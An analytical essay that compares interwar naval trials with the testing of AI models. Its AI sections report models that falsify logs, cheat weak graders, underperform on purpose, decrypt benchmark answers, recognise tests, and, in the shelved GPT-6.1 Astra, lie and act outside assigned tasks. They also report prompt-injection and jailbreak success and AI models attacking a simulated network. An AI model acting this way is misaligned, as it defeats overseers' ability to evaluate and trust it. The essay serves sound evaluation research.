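Even an unskilled attacker can try repeatedly. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of hidden instructions, which attackers plant in material that a model reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the figures would be about 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The lower actual figures suggest that some of the test's targets were much harder to attack than others. For an AI agent that reads messages from thousands of strangers, the result for a hundred attempts is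 probably more relevant than the result for one.

### A company network with nobody defending it

Testers can also make the model the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute does this on "cyber ranges," simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

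Three conditions made the attack easier. Nobody was defending the network, so no one could notice the intrusion and disconnect a machine. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, which are meant to stop them from helping with such attacks. The models also started with more access than the institute had intended, because of a setup error.

With the safeguards off, the test measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. That is still the right measure if someone might steal a model or get around its safeguards. Because the models had extra access, the test cannot show how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point. Rerunning it with the error corrected would show this.

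The lack of defenders is the hardest limitation to judge and the closest parallel to Dönitz's mock convoy. A security team might stop an attack that succeeds every time on an unattended network, or might notice it too late. Testers could find out by adding a team that watches the network and responds, and letting both sides learn over several rounds. The naval cases suggest that adding such a team can matter a great deal, but they cannot show how much it would here.

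### When nobody finds a way in

When a red team breaks into something, the weakness is real under the conditions of the test. Hederman got into New York's magazine, and the OpenAI models took over the network. A real enemy might not do the same, just as the Germans never used the attack that worried the British. But a developer can often fix a weakness without knowing whether an enemy would exploit it.

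Failed attacks are much harder to learn from. Anthropic ran into this with filters designed to stop Claude from giving dangerous information. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat an early version, and nobody found a single approach that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, Anthropic put a revised version online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single approach that worked on every level.

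The revised version refused fewer harmless requests, so the two groups attacked slightly different systems. Even so, the first group's failure was a poor guide to what the second would achieve. The calculation for 10,000 clean runs does not help here, because it assumes every run has the same chance of failure. That chance rises when attackers learn from earlier attempts, share what they find or get better tools.

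Attackers can also improve quickly. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the institute's hardest network, but anyone who concluded from this that the network was secure would have been wrong within months. A report that a red team found nothing is therefore useful only if it states who attacked, how long they had and what they knew, so that others can tell when a stronger attacker has made the result obsolete.

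## How testing changes the people and models that are tested

Tests can change whoever takes them. A captain remembers which moves an exercise rewarded, and his superiors may promote him for making them. A developer may use a model's test results to train it further. This can go wrong, as it did in the American submarine force, where peacetime exercises exaggerated a danger and taught captains to fear it.

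### How submarine captains learned to hide

American submarines of the 1920s were too slow to keep up with the fleet, so the Fleet Problems often left them out. When they did take part, aircraft "sank" many of them, as in Fleet Problem XIII. Hoffman (2013) writes in *America Adapting* that officers came to believe aircraft could find submarines very easily, and that crews learned to hide and report sightings more than to attack. In peacetime maneuvers, a captain who acted boldly and got caught could expect a reprimand, while careful officers who kept good paperwork rose to command.

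The safest method seemed to be the "sound attack," in which the captain stayed deep and aimed by sonar alone. Crews did not practice surface attacks at night, which German submarines later used with great success.

Accounts differ on how widespread the fear of aircraft was. Rear Admiral Thomas Withers, who took command of the Pacific Fleet's submarines in January 1941, recalled in a U.S. Naval Institute article that many submariners still doubted aircraft could find them. From the air, his staff could see a submarine 125 feet down in good conditions. To convince the doubters, pilots dropped small firecracker bombs on submarines they sighted, and several crews found bombs on deck when they surfaced. But the pilots presumably knew roughly where the submarines were training, while a Japanese pilot would have had much more ocean to search.

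Withers also ordered every submarine to dive to its maximum tested depth, 250 to 300 feet, at least once on each trip from Pearl Harbor. Submarines had done this only once every two or three years. The dives exposed weak pipes and taught crews how to escape. Early in the war, a Japanese destroyer almost caught the submarine Plunger on the surface near Tokyo Bay. Plunger dived at once to its test depth, and the depth charges that followed exploded well above it.

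Going deep thus helped submarines escape, but it was a poor way to attack. The submarine command's official history, which Hoffman quotes, concluded that sound attacks from deep water were "of negligible importance."

### Poor results and new captains

The submarine Gudgeon made one of the first war patrols and, as ordered, moved slowly underwater by day. When it returned, headquarters criticized the captain for his slow progress and for not attacking on the surface at night. Headquarters had taken 51 days to start criticizing captains for following its own instructions. According to the official history, by late summer a captain who followed the doctrine of late 1941 would undoubtedly have lost his command.

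Accounts differ on how many captains actually lost their commands. Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975), the best-known history of the campaign, says about 40 of 135 did in 1942, mostly because they had achieved too little. Junge (2018), in *The First Skipper Problem*, checked the records and found 29 of 131. Ten left because of their physical or mental health and only 14 because of poor patrols. Five of those 14 later commanded submarines again.

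The next table combines Junge's count with tonnage from Dienesch (2004), in *Radar and the American Submarine War, 1941-1945*, and patrol numbers from Hoffman.

| Year | Patrols | Merchant tons sunk by submarines | Tons per patrol | Captains relieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | about 350 | 612,000 | 1,700 | 29 |
| 1943 | about 350 | 1,312,000 | 3,700 | 18 |
| 1944 | about 520 | 2,389,000 | 4,600 | 8 |

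Powers writes that the Navy never found a reliable way to identify good captains in advance, so it relieved those who sank too little over two patrols. Those two patrols were also a test, and a noisy one. Junge counts almost 200 patrols in the first year (fewer than Hoffman does), of which 64 had a confirmed sinking. If every captain had the same one-in-three chance of a sinking on each patrol, the chance of two patrols in a row without one would be (2/3)² = 4/9, or 44 percent. A strict rule would therefore have removed nearly half of a group of equally good captains. Few captains were relieved for poor patrols, which suggests that admirals made many allowances.

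Superiors could also misjudge a captain for other reasons. In 1942, Dudley Morton's superior called Morton's submarine, the Dolphin, filthy, said he was incompetent to fix it, and removed him. Another officer, who had played football with Morton at the Naval Academy, got him a second submarine, and Morton became one of the most successful captains of the war.

### Captains, torpedoes or radar?

Many historians put more of the blame on equipment. In *Execute Against Japan*, Holwitt describes crews making daring attacks only for their torpedoes to fail. In April 1943, for example, the submarine Seawolf fired nine torpedoes at a freighter in three attacks, but the ship was still afloat when Seawolf left. Junge's figures also support this view. In 1942, the most aggressive captains, those who made ten or more attacks on a patrol, sank 13 ships in 35 attacks (37 percent) over three patrols. In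 1944, such captains sank 65 ships in 120 attacks (54 percent) over 11 patrols.

Faulty torpedoes cannot explain why some captains never fired. Junge counted 76 patrols in the first year, about 38 percent of that year's total, that made no attack. Over the whole war, the figure for the Pacific was about 28 percent, even though targets were scarce by 1945. Excessive caution may explain part of the difference, but captains in 1942 also had less intelligence about where to find Japanese ships.

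Dienesch argues that radar mattered most. A new set that could detect surface ships reached the submarines during 1942, and one leading captain found it more than doubled his search range. On the night of July 4, 1943, the submarine Snook used it to find a gap between a convoy's escorts and attacked three times. Radar made such attacks less dangerous, so a captain who stayed on the surface in 1943 was not necessarily braver than one who had gone deep in 1942.

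Powers replies that intelligence could put a submarine in the right area, but its captain still had to take risks to find and sink the ships. That is true, but it doesn't show that replacing captains caused most of the improvement. Better torpedoes can't explain all of it either, because tonnage per patrol more than doubled in 1943 even though the last torpedo fault remained until the autumn. The changes overlapped too much for anyone to separate their effects. Sound attacks provide stronger evidence about testing, because the Navy prepared its captains to make them and found within months that they hardly ever worked.

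### How an error in a test becomes a habit

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that sinking an enemy ship is worth 1 point and losing a submarine costs 5. A periscope attack succeeds 40 percent of the time, and a sound attack succeeds 5 percent of the time and is perfectly safe. If umpires assume that the enemy destroys 10 percent of submarines that use their periscopes, the average scores are:

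periscope attack: 0.40 − (0.10 × 5) = −0.10

sound attack: 0.05

If the real loss rate is only 2 percent, the periscope attack is worth 0.40 − (0.02 × 5) = 0.30, six times as much as the sound attack. But captains who learn from the exercises will choose the sound attack, and an admiral who promotes the best scorers will promote captains who prefer it. More exercises make this worse, because crews get better at the wrong tactic while the umpires' assumption stays the same.

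Rough damage rules did little harm in the carrier exercises, but here one wrong number reverses the ranking.

### Training models to score well

AI developers use scores much more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the grader makes a consistent mistake, training rewards whatever exploits it. Rewarding agents for passing Vaid's faulty programming test, for instance, would have taught them to cheat. Developers also compare several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best.

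In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how training changed OpenAI's model o3. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task. In one test, the model recorded measurements that were over a limit, and testers checked whether it would falsify the log. A version from late in capability training misbehaved in 95.2 percent of attempts. The released model, after further training that included safety training, did so in 0.7 percent. Metagaming also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 percent.

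The researchers could not tell whether this apparent success meant that o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. A second test gives some reason for doubt. Testers told the model that a high score would prevent its release, then checked whether it answered badly on purpose. Between the same two versions, deliberate bad answers rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent and metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent.

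*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), gives a newer example. On a benchmark that tempts models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, and hardly ever in most scenarios, while Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 percent of the time. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The work took a couple of days and included only one such task. It does not show that Anthropic trained the model on similar temptations, though a model that had learned to recognize them would produce this pattern.

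A model that recognizes a test can also score higher than its ability warrants. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes realized which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Answers obtained this way reveal little about how well the model would search when a user's question has no answer key.

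### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Usually another model checks this reasoning for remarks such as "this might be a test." This method misses anything the tested model does not write down.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity to predict whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes scored above 0.7 on all six models examined. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random test prompt as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe may be detecting differences in style between the prompts, and the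 model may never use the information.

The reported figures for test awareness are high and mostly rising. The share of safety tests in which o3 explicitly remarked on being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during training that included no such tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that a laboratory in Singapore gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 percent. Chinese models had been close to zero a few months earlier, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

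According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report published with the model), in 43 percent of test conversations the model's internal activity suggested that it thought it was in a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Kimi's 60 percent measures something different, so it does not show that Kimi is more aware than Mythos. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticizes the system card for giving little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a reader cannot correct a safety score without this information.

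### How much awareness changes behavior

Awareness of being tested does not always change a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. As o3's awareness rose during training, its rate of misbehavior fluctuated with no clear trend.

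The best evidence compares tests with real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) looked at how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave well only when someone is testing them.

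Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents about the task. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them correctly what it measured raised their success rates substantially, and giving them a false purpose lowered those rates. The models with the largest gaps were also the ones that most often guessed the purpose wrong. Similarly, a submarine captain who thought umpires were judging his stealth would have behaved differently from one who thought they were counting hits.

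*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) supports this explanation. The model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with requests from a safety dataset when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability rather than a test of its limits.

In other cases, models behave better when they are aware of being tested. When peralice added a line saying that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on it fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Ivanov quotes a system card in which Anthropic reports a moderate rise in misbehavior after weakening one of a model's internal signals linked to being tested. Weakening random signals had a much smaller effect, so the rise probably wasn't caused only by general damage to the model.

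The size and direction of the effect therefore depend on the model and the task, and no single correction will work for every score. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the tests.

### Making tests more like real use

Testers can try to make tests harder to recognize by adding realistic files and tool responses, but more detail is not always enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models.

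Developers can also build tests from public chat records, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) suggest in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, because models may recognize prompts that testers have written. There is some evidence that real requests look different to models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03 percent of responses in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, far below the rates in their safety tests, though the samples came from different models. However, real conversations contain few of the dangerous situations that testers most want to study.

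A test may be the wrong one even when the model mistakes it for real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that designs a company's security systems in a convincing simulation but will do a different job once deployed. American submariners knew that the ocean and the aircraft in their exercises were real, but the exercises still misled them about the danger.

Another proposal is to remove information about tests from models' training text. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam (2026) thinks this is technically feasible but acknowledges that the case for it rests mainly on intuition and conceptual arguments. Removing the information also would not stop a model from noticing that a task looks artificial.

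### Why a critique is harder with a model

The crews in a Fleet Problem and the officers who judged them always knew it was an exercise. At the critique, a captain could explain that he had stayed deep because the umpires counted any submarine sighted by aircraft as lost, and others could ask whether he would do the same in war. A model may adapt to a test without disclosing it, and training can make its explanations less informative. If developers penalize a model for writing that it suspects a test, it may keep adapting but stop writing about its suspicion. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

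Yet the submarine force held open critiques for almost two decades and still went to war with the wrong tactics. Officers could discuss each decision honestly without discovering that aircraft were less dangerous than they all assumed. Comparing behavior in tests with behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, can reveal such a shared error without relying on the model's explanations. AI developers can start making that comparison as soon as a few people are using a model, whereas the Navy had to wait until the war began.

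## How test results reached the people who decided

The officers who ran trials and exercises seldom decided what ships to build or where to base the fleet, but reported to the people who did. A sound result could reach those people without the conditions under which it held, or reach them intact and change nothing. This can make it hard to tell, after a disaster, whether the test was bad or its readers misunderstood it. Historians disagree about this in the case of asdic, Britain's early sonar.

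### What asdic could find

An asdic set sends a pulse of sound through the water and picks up the echo from a submarine's hull. The direction of the beam gives the submarine's bearing, and the echo's delay gives its distance. The British developed asdic just too late for the First World War, and Weapons and Warfare points out that combat had therefore never exposed its limits.

Franklin (2001), in *British anti submarine tactics 1926-1940*, used official and private papers to find out what the navy's anti-submarine specialists believed by 1939. They did not think asdic could clear even a small area of submarines, but they gave a ship within about ten miles of an accurately reported submarine a fair chance of hunting it down.

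Both statements can be true, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose asdic reaches 1,500 yards to each side of a ship. At 15 knots, the ship searches a strip about 1.5 nautical miles wide and covers about 22 square miles an hour. A submarine dives ten miles away and moves off at 3 knots. The ship arrives 40 minutes later, when the submarine must be within two miles of where it dived. That leaves a circle of about 13 square miles, which the ship can search in a little over half an hour.

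If the submarine dives 50 miles away, the ship needs three hours and 20 minutes to get there. By then the submarine could be anywhere in a circle with a ten-mile radius. The circle covers 314 square miles, which would take 14 hours to search, and it keeps growing while the ship searches. Asdic was therefore useful near a convoy, where an attack gave away the submarine's position, but nearly useless for patrolling the open ocean.

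### Did the trials mislead the navy, or did the navy misread them?

Murray, in a 1981 article, blames the Royal Navy's trials of its anti-submarine tactics, which were held only by day, in good weather, in limited areas and for short periods. The navy's exercises focused almost entirely on protecting the battle fleet, and it did little to prepare to defend slow merchant convoys. It also assumed that submarines would attack only while submerged. Stephen Roskill, the official historian of the war at sea, had earlier made much the same case.

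Murray's best evidence is what senior people said. In 1935 a minister told the cabinet that the Admiralty was less worried about submarines than it had been in the last war. Two years later the Naval Staff claimed that modern defenses largely robbed submarines of their invisibility. Weapons and Warfare reprints a speech to Parliament arguing that each convoy would need fewer escorts because detection had improved so much. The Admiralty did not substantially increase its anti-submarine forces until 1939. German naval planners believed the British claims too. In October 1938, a staff study concluded that submarines could not expect great success against Britain.

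Franklin argues that the navy did not neglect anti-submarine warfare. By 1939 it had trained specialists who understood asdic's limits and were ready to advise commanders. Franklin blames the organization of the Naval Staff, whose planners thought asdic could search wide areas of ocean. They sent ships on patrol when those ships might have been escorting convoys. On September 17, 1939, a German submarine sank the aircraft carrier Courageous while it was on one of these patrols.

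Franklin also checked the specialists' forecast against the first nine months of the war. Ships with asdic had a good chance of damaging or destroying a submarine that attacked or showed itself nearby. This supports the narrow claim about hunting a submarine whose position is known, but it does not show how often submarines gave themselves away. The nine months also ended before German packs began their successful night attacks in the autumn of 1940.

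Much of the disagreement depends on who counts as "the navy". Murray mostly quotes ministers and the Naval Staff, while Franklin studied the specialists, and Franklin's finding about the planners confirms the overconfidence at the top. They still differ over whether the trials caused it. Short trials in small areas could support a claim about a ship close to a submarine, which is how the specialists read them. Planners went well beyond the evidence when they applied the same success to the whole Atlantic, so on this point their reading of the results seems more at fault than the trials.

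Franklin argues that the navy knew submarines might attack on the surface but had no effective answer until radar. The navy had reason to know. According to Weapons and Warfare, more than a third of German submarine attacks in the Atlantic and British home waters in the last year of the First World War were made on the surface at night.

British submariners had practiced something similar. Hezlet, in *British and Allied Submarine Operations in World War II*, writes that submarines in the Mediterranean held night exercises without lights in 1938 and 1939 and also tried pack tactics. Captain Ruck-Keene "at last" got the fleet to accept unlit night exercises for its combined maneuvers of 1939. Both sides can cite this evidence, because some British officers clearly understood the danger but the wider fleet took up unlit exercises only months before the war. Caution may explain part of the delay,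 since the navy had lost three submarines in exercise accidents soon after the First World War.

Hezlet also reports that British submariners still considered a submerged periscope attack by day by far the most effective. A submarine playing the enemy would therefore usually have given asdic crews the kind of target their sets could find.

Franklin's defense also overlooks that testers could have shown, without radar, that they had no protection against surface attacks at night. If submarines had made such an attack on a mock convoy, the escorts would probably have missed most of them, and it would have been harder to tell Parliament that convoys needed fewer escorts. An open critique, like the ones in which American commanders defended their decisions after each Fleet Problem, might also have helped. A planner who had to defend ocean patrols in front of asdic officers would at least have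 heard the objection.

### The mock raids on Pearl Harbor

The exercises in Hawaii correctly showed that carrier aircraft could surprise Oahu, and many of the people in charge knew it. The Army and Navy held Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 there in February 1932, a month before Fleet Problem XIII. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell left Blue's battleships behind and took Lexington and Saratoga toward Oahu. Before dawn on Sunday, February 7, he launched about 150 aircraft and surprised the defenders. In March 1938, during Fleet Problem XIX, Ernest King brought Saratoga within about 100 miles of the island under cover of bad weather and surprised the defenders again.

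Some details are wrong or doubtful in popular accounts of these raids, which often present them as exact forecasts of December 7, 1941, that the Navy ignored. The 1932 raid was part of an invasion exercise, not a Fleet Problem. In that exercise, the war had already begun and the defenders knew that enemy troops were coming. Blue's battleships were at sea on the attacking side, so Yarnell's pilots could not rehearse an attack on a line of anchored battleships. It is safer to disregard the popular story that the Army had the umpires' ruling overturned on the grounds that attacking on a Sunday was unfair, because accounts that include it rarely cite a document from 1932.

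The raids showed that carriers could approach Oahu unseen and attack at dawn, but not that Japan would attack during peacetime with six carriers and about 350 aircraft, or that torpedoes would do much of the damage to the battleships. In February 1941, the Navy Department told the fleet that torpedo planes needed at least 75 feet of water. Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep. The department corrected this in June, warning that shallow water did not guarantee safety, but the fleet still had no torpedo nets around its battleships in December.

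In March 1941, the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, jointly wrote that the most likely and dangerous attack on Oahu would be an air attack from carriers, probably at dawn and possibly without warning. But they had too few patrol aircraft to search in every direction every day. On November 27, Washington warned that the Philippines and Southeast Asia were likely targets. On the morning of the Japanese attack, Army radar operators detected the approaching planes more than 130 miles away, but the officer who took their call assumed they were American bombers.

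So the general forecast had reached the right people, but they had no reason to believe it applied on that particular morning, and the exercises could not have given them one. Repeating Yarnell's raid would only have confirmed what Martin and Bellinger already thought.

### Admiral Richardson's protest

Admiral James Richardson, who took command of the US Fleet in January 1940, objected to basing it at Pearl Harbor. The fleet had gone to Hawaii that spring for its exercises, and Washington ordered it to stay there to deter Japan. Richardson protested by letter and, in October, to President Franklin Roosevelt in person. Roosevelt replaced him early in 1941.

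Richardson's letters, which the congressional inquiry into the attack published in 1946, were mainly about supplies and readiness, and they give little sign that he understood the mock raids better than his superiors did. Pearl Harbor lacked docks, stores and training facilities, and he thought the fleet could prepare for war better from the West Coast. He argued that an unprepared fleet would not deter anyone. After British torpedo planes crippled Italian battleships in the harbor at Taranto in November 1940, the Chief of Naval Operations asked him about torpedo nets. Richardson answered that nets inside Pearl Harbor were neither necessary nor practicable.

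Richardson's protest is therefore weak evidence that leaders dismissed a test result, and better evidence of institutional pressure. Roosevelt had a diplomatic reason for keeping the fleet in Hawaii, and an admiral's practical objections did not outweigh it. Moving the fleet would probably have saved the battleships, but not for the reasons Richardson gave.

### Anthropic's August risk report

AI developers try to connect test results to decisions by setting thresholds in advance. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since rapid progress could leave too little time to make new models safe. As Cotra (2026) summarizes the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly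 the cause.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less sure of this than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Readers therefore depended more on Anthropic's own estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. The company wrote publicly that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2," and news coverage such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this.

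METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

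The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate. But the company could not measure its acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its warning threshold at the time.

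An important qualification was lost here, as with asdic, but at a different point. British planners misunderstood what their specialists knew about asdic, while the uncertainty that Anthropic's staff stated in the private version was missing from the public one.

METR had found a problem in one of Anthropic's reports before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report. The evaluators agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. They found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, partly because its staff survey was small and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that outsiders cannot catch if they see only a summary of the survey.

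### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published its own estimate of the acceleration alongside its November review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. Brinsa adds that METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

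Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A combined benchmark score gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gave 1.4.

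News coverage soon dropped some of these conditions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarizing an Associated Press story, stated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, where testers can grade the results clearly. It is much less certain that the gain extends to open-ended research.

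METR also based its case on more than the published numbers. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

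This is a reasonable motive for some of the redactions, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing methods for speeding it up could make things worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. The US Navy also had a good reason to keep its magnetic exploder secret, but that secrecy kept the device from the submarine crews who might have found its faults before the war.

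Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump in ability instead of a lasting change of pace. Scores from unreleased models made that argument hard to sustain. Mowshowitz wants fewer redactions and suggests that Congress demand the full report. It would also be useful for a second independent group to read the report, since that group could check METR's judgment without giving competitors the details.

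The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. METR saw far more for the November assessment, and although Anthropic also redacted far more, METR could say where a redaction had affected its conclusions. The public learned more from the November assessment, even with most of the key evidence missing.

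In the same week as METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's review may have influenced that change, but the timing alone is not enough to establish this.

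### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a test result did change a release. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the new model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

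The testers and the people who decided all worked for OpenAI, so the result did not have to leave the company. A failed test was also easier to act on than a passed one, which might have meant only that the model recognized the test. And waiting was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell, because GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and two cheaper models had followed.

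The decision shows that a company will sometimes shelve a release despite commercial pressure. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's standard was a good one. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, while the Journal's account suggests something more serious. Without the scores and the required level, outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate. Staff might also still use the model inside the company, where an agent that exceeds its instructions could do harm.

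The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can check whether the tests predicted how it would have behaved with them. But OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the company published both models' results on the same alignment tests, and the level it required, others could see how much had changed in those weeks and compare the newer model's scores with its behavior in use.

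## What was learned in war and in deployment

Once a weapon or a model is in use, people can record how it performs under real conditions instead of predicting it. But by the time they learn of a failure, the harm has happened, and someone has to notice the failure, survive it and describe it correctly. Submarine captains, for example, mistook premature torpedo explosions for hits.

### How the Pacific Fleet changed its tactics

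After a battle, American commanders wrote action reports describing what their forces had seen, done and lost. According to Golden Arrow Research's *Navy Action and Operational Reports WWII* (2020), Admiral Nimitz's command sent Washington summaries of the reports from its fleets and task forces for use in planning.

Nimitz's staff learned from reports of the night battles off Guadalcanal how information had overwhelmed the captains. In November 1942, Nimitz ordered every ship to set up a combat information center (CIC) to collect and assess reports from all sources. Hone writes that Nimitz's order explained the center's purpose but deliberately left its form to the ships.

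Ships tried different arrangements and reported what worked. The destroyer Fletcher had been last in Callaghan's line on November 13. Its second-in-command, Joseph Wylie, stood at the edge of the radar room, watched the displays, and told the captain and the weapons officers where the targets were. Nimitz brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to help develop a formal method, and by late 1943 Wylie was running a school for captains and crews in the combat zone.

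Early in the war, a radar officer might have noted contacts on a board propped on his knee. By 1945, according to the Navy's magazine CIC (1945), the combat information center of a model light cruiser was a darkened room with 27 people. Some plotted ships and aircraft, while others passed on reports from lookouts. An "evaluator", usually the ship's second-in-command, interpreted the information and advised the captain. Most of the other officers needed less experience at sea. The staff of one carrier's center had included a lawyer, a professor and a meat salesman. Even then, the U.S. Navy's *CIC Manual* described its contents as best practices and "not doctrine", and asked ships to report better procedures.

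Hone calls these trials parallel experiments, but they were not controlled, because ships fought different enemies and their radar was improving at the same time. The trials could still show which arrangements were practical, because a captain knew whether he had understood the battle. Burke reported after Cape Saint George that there had been no confusion at any time.

A well-informed captain could still find himself among unfamiliar ships with no common plan. The Pacific Fleet first tried to fix this with separate bulletins and letters, which multiplied until they overlapped and conflicted. In April 1943, Nimitz told a small board to revise the fleet's cruising instructions, using combat reports and interviews with officers back from the fighting. The board went beyond its orders and produced the manual PAC-10 by June.

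Prewar manuals had a code for large battles. According to Hone, "1L" meant fighting on the same course as the enemy at 21,000 to 27,000 yards, and "2M" meant fighting on the opposite course at 17,000 to 21,000 yards. PAC-10 extended this system to small groups and gave them standard formations. An admiral could now direct ships he had never worked with "without exchanging a mass of special instructions."

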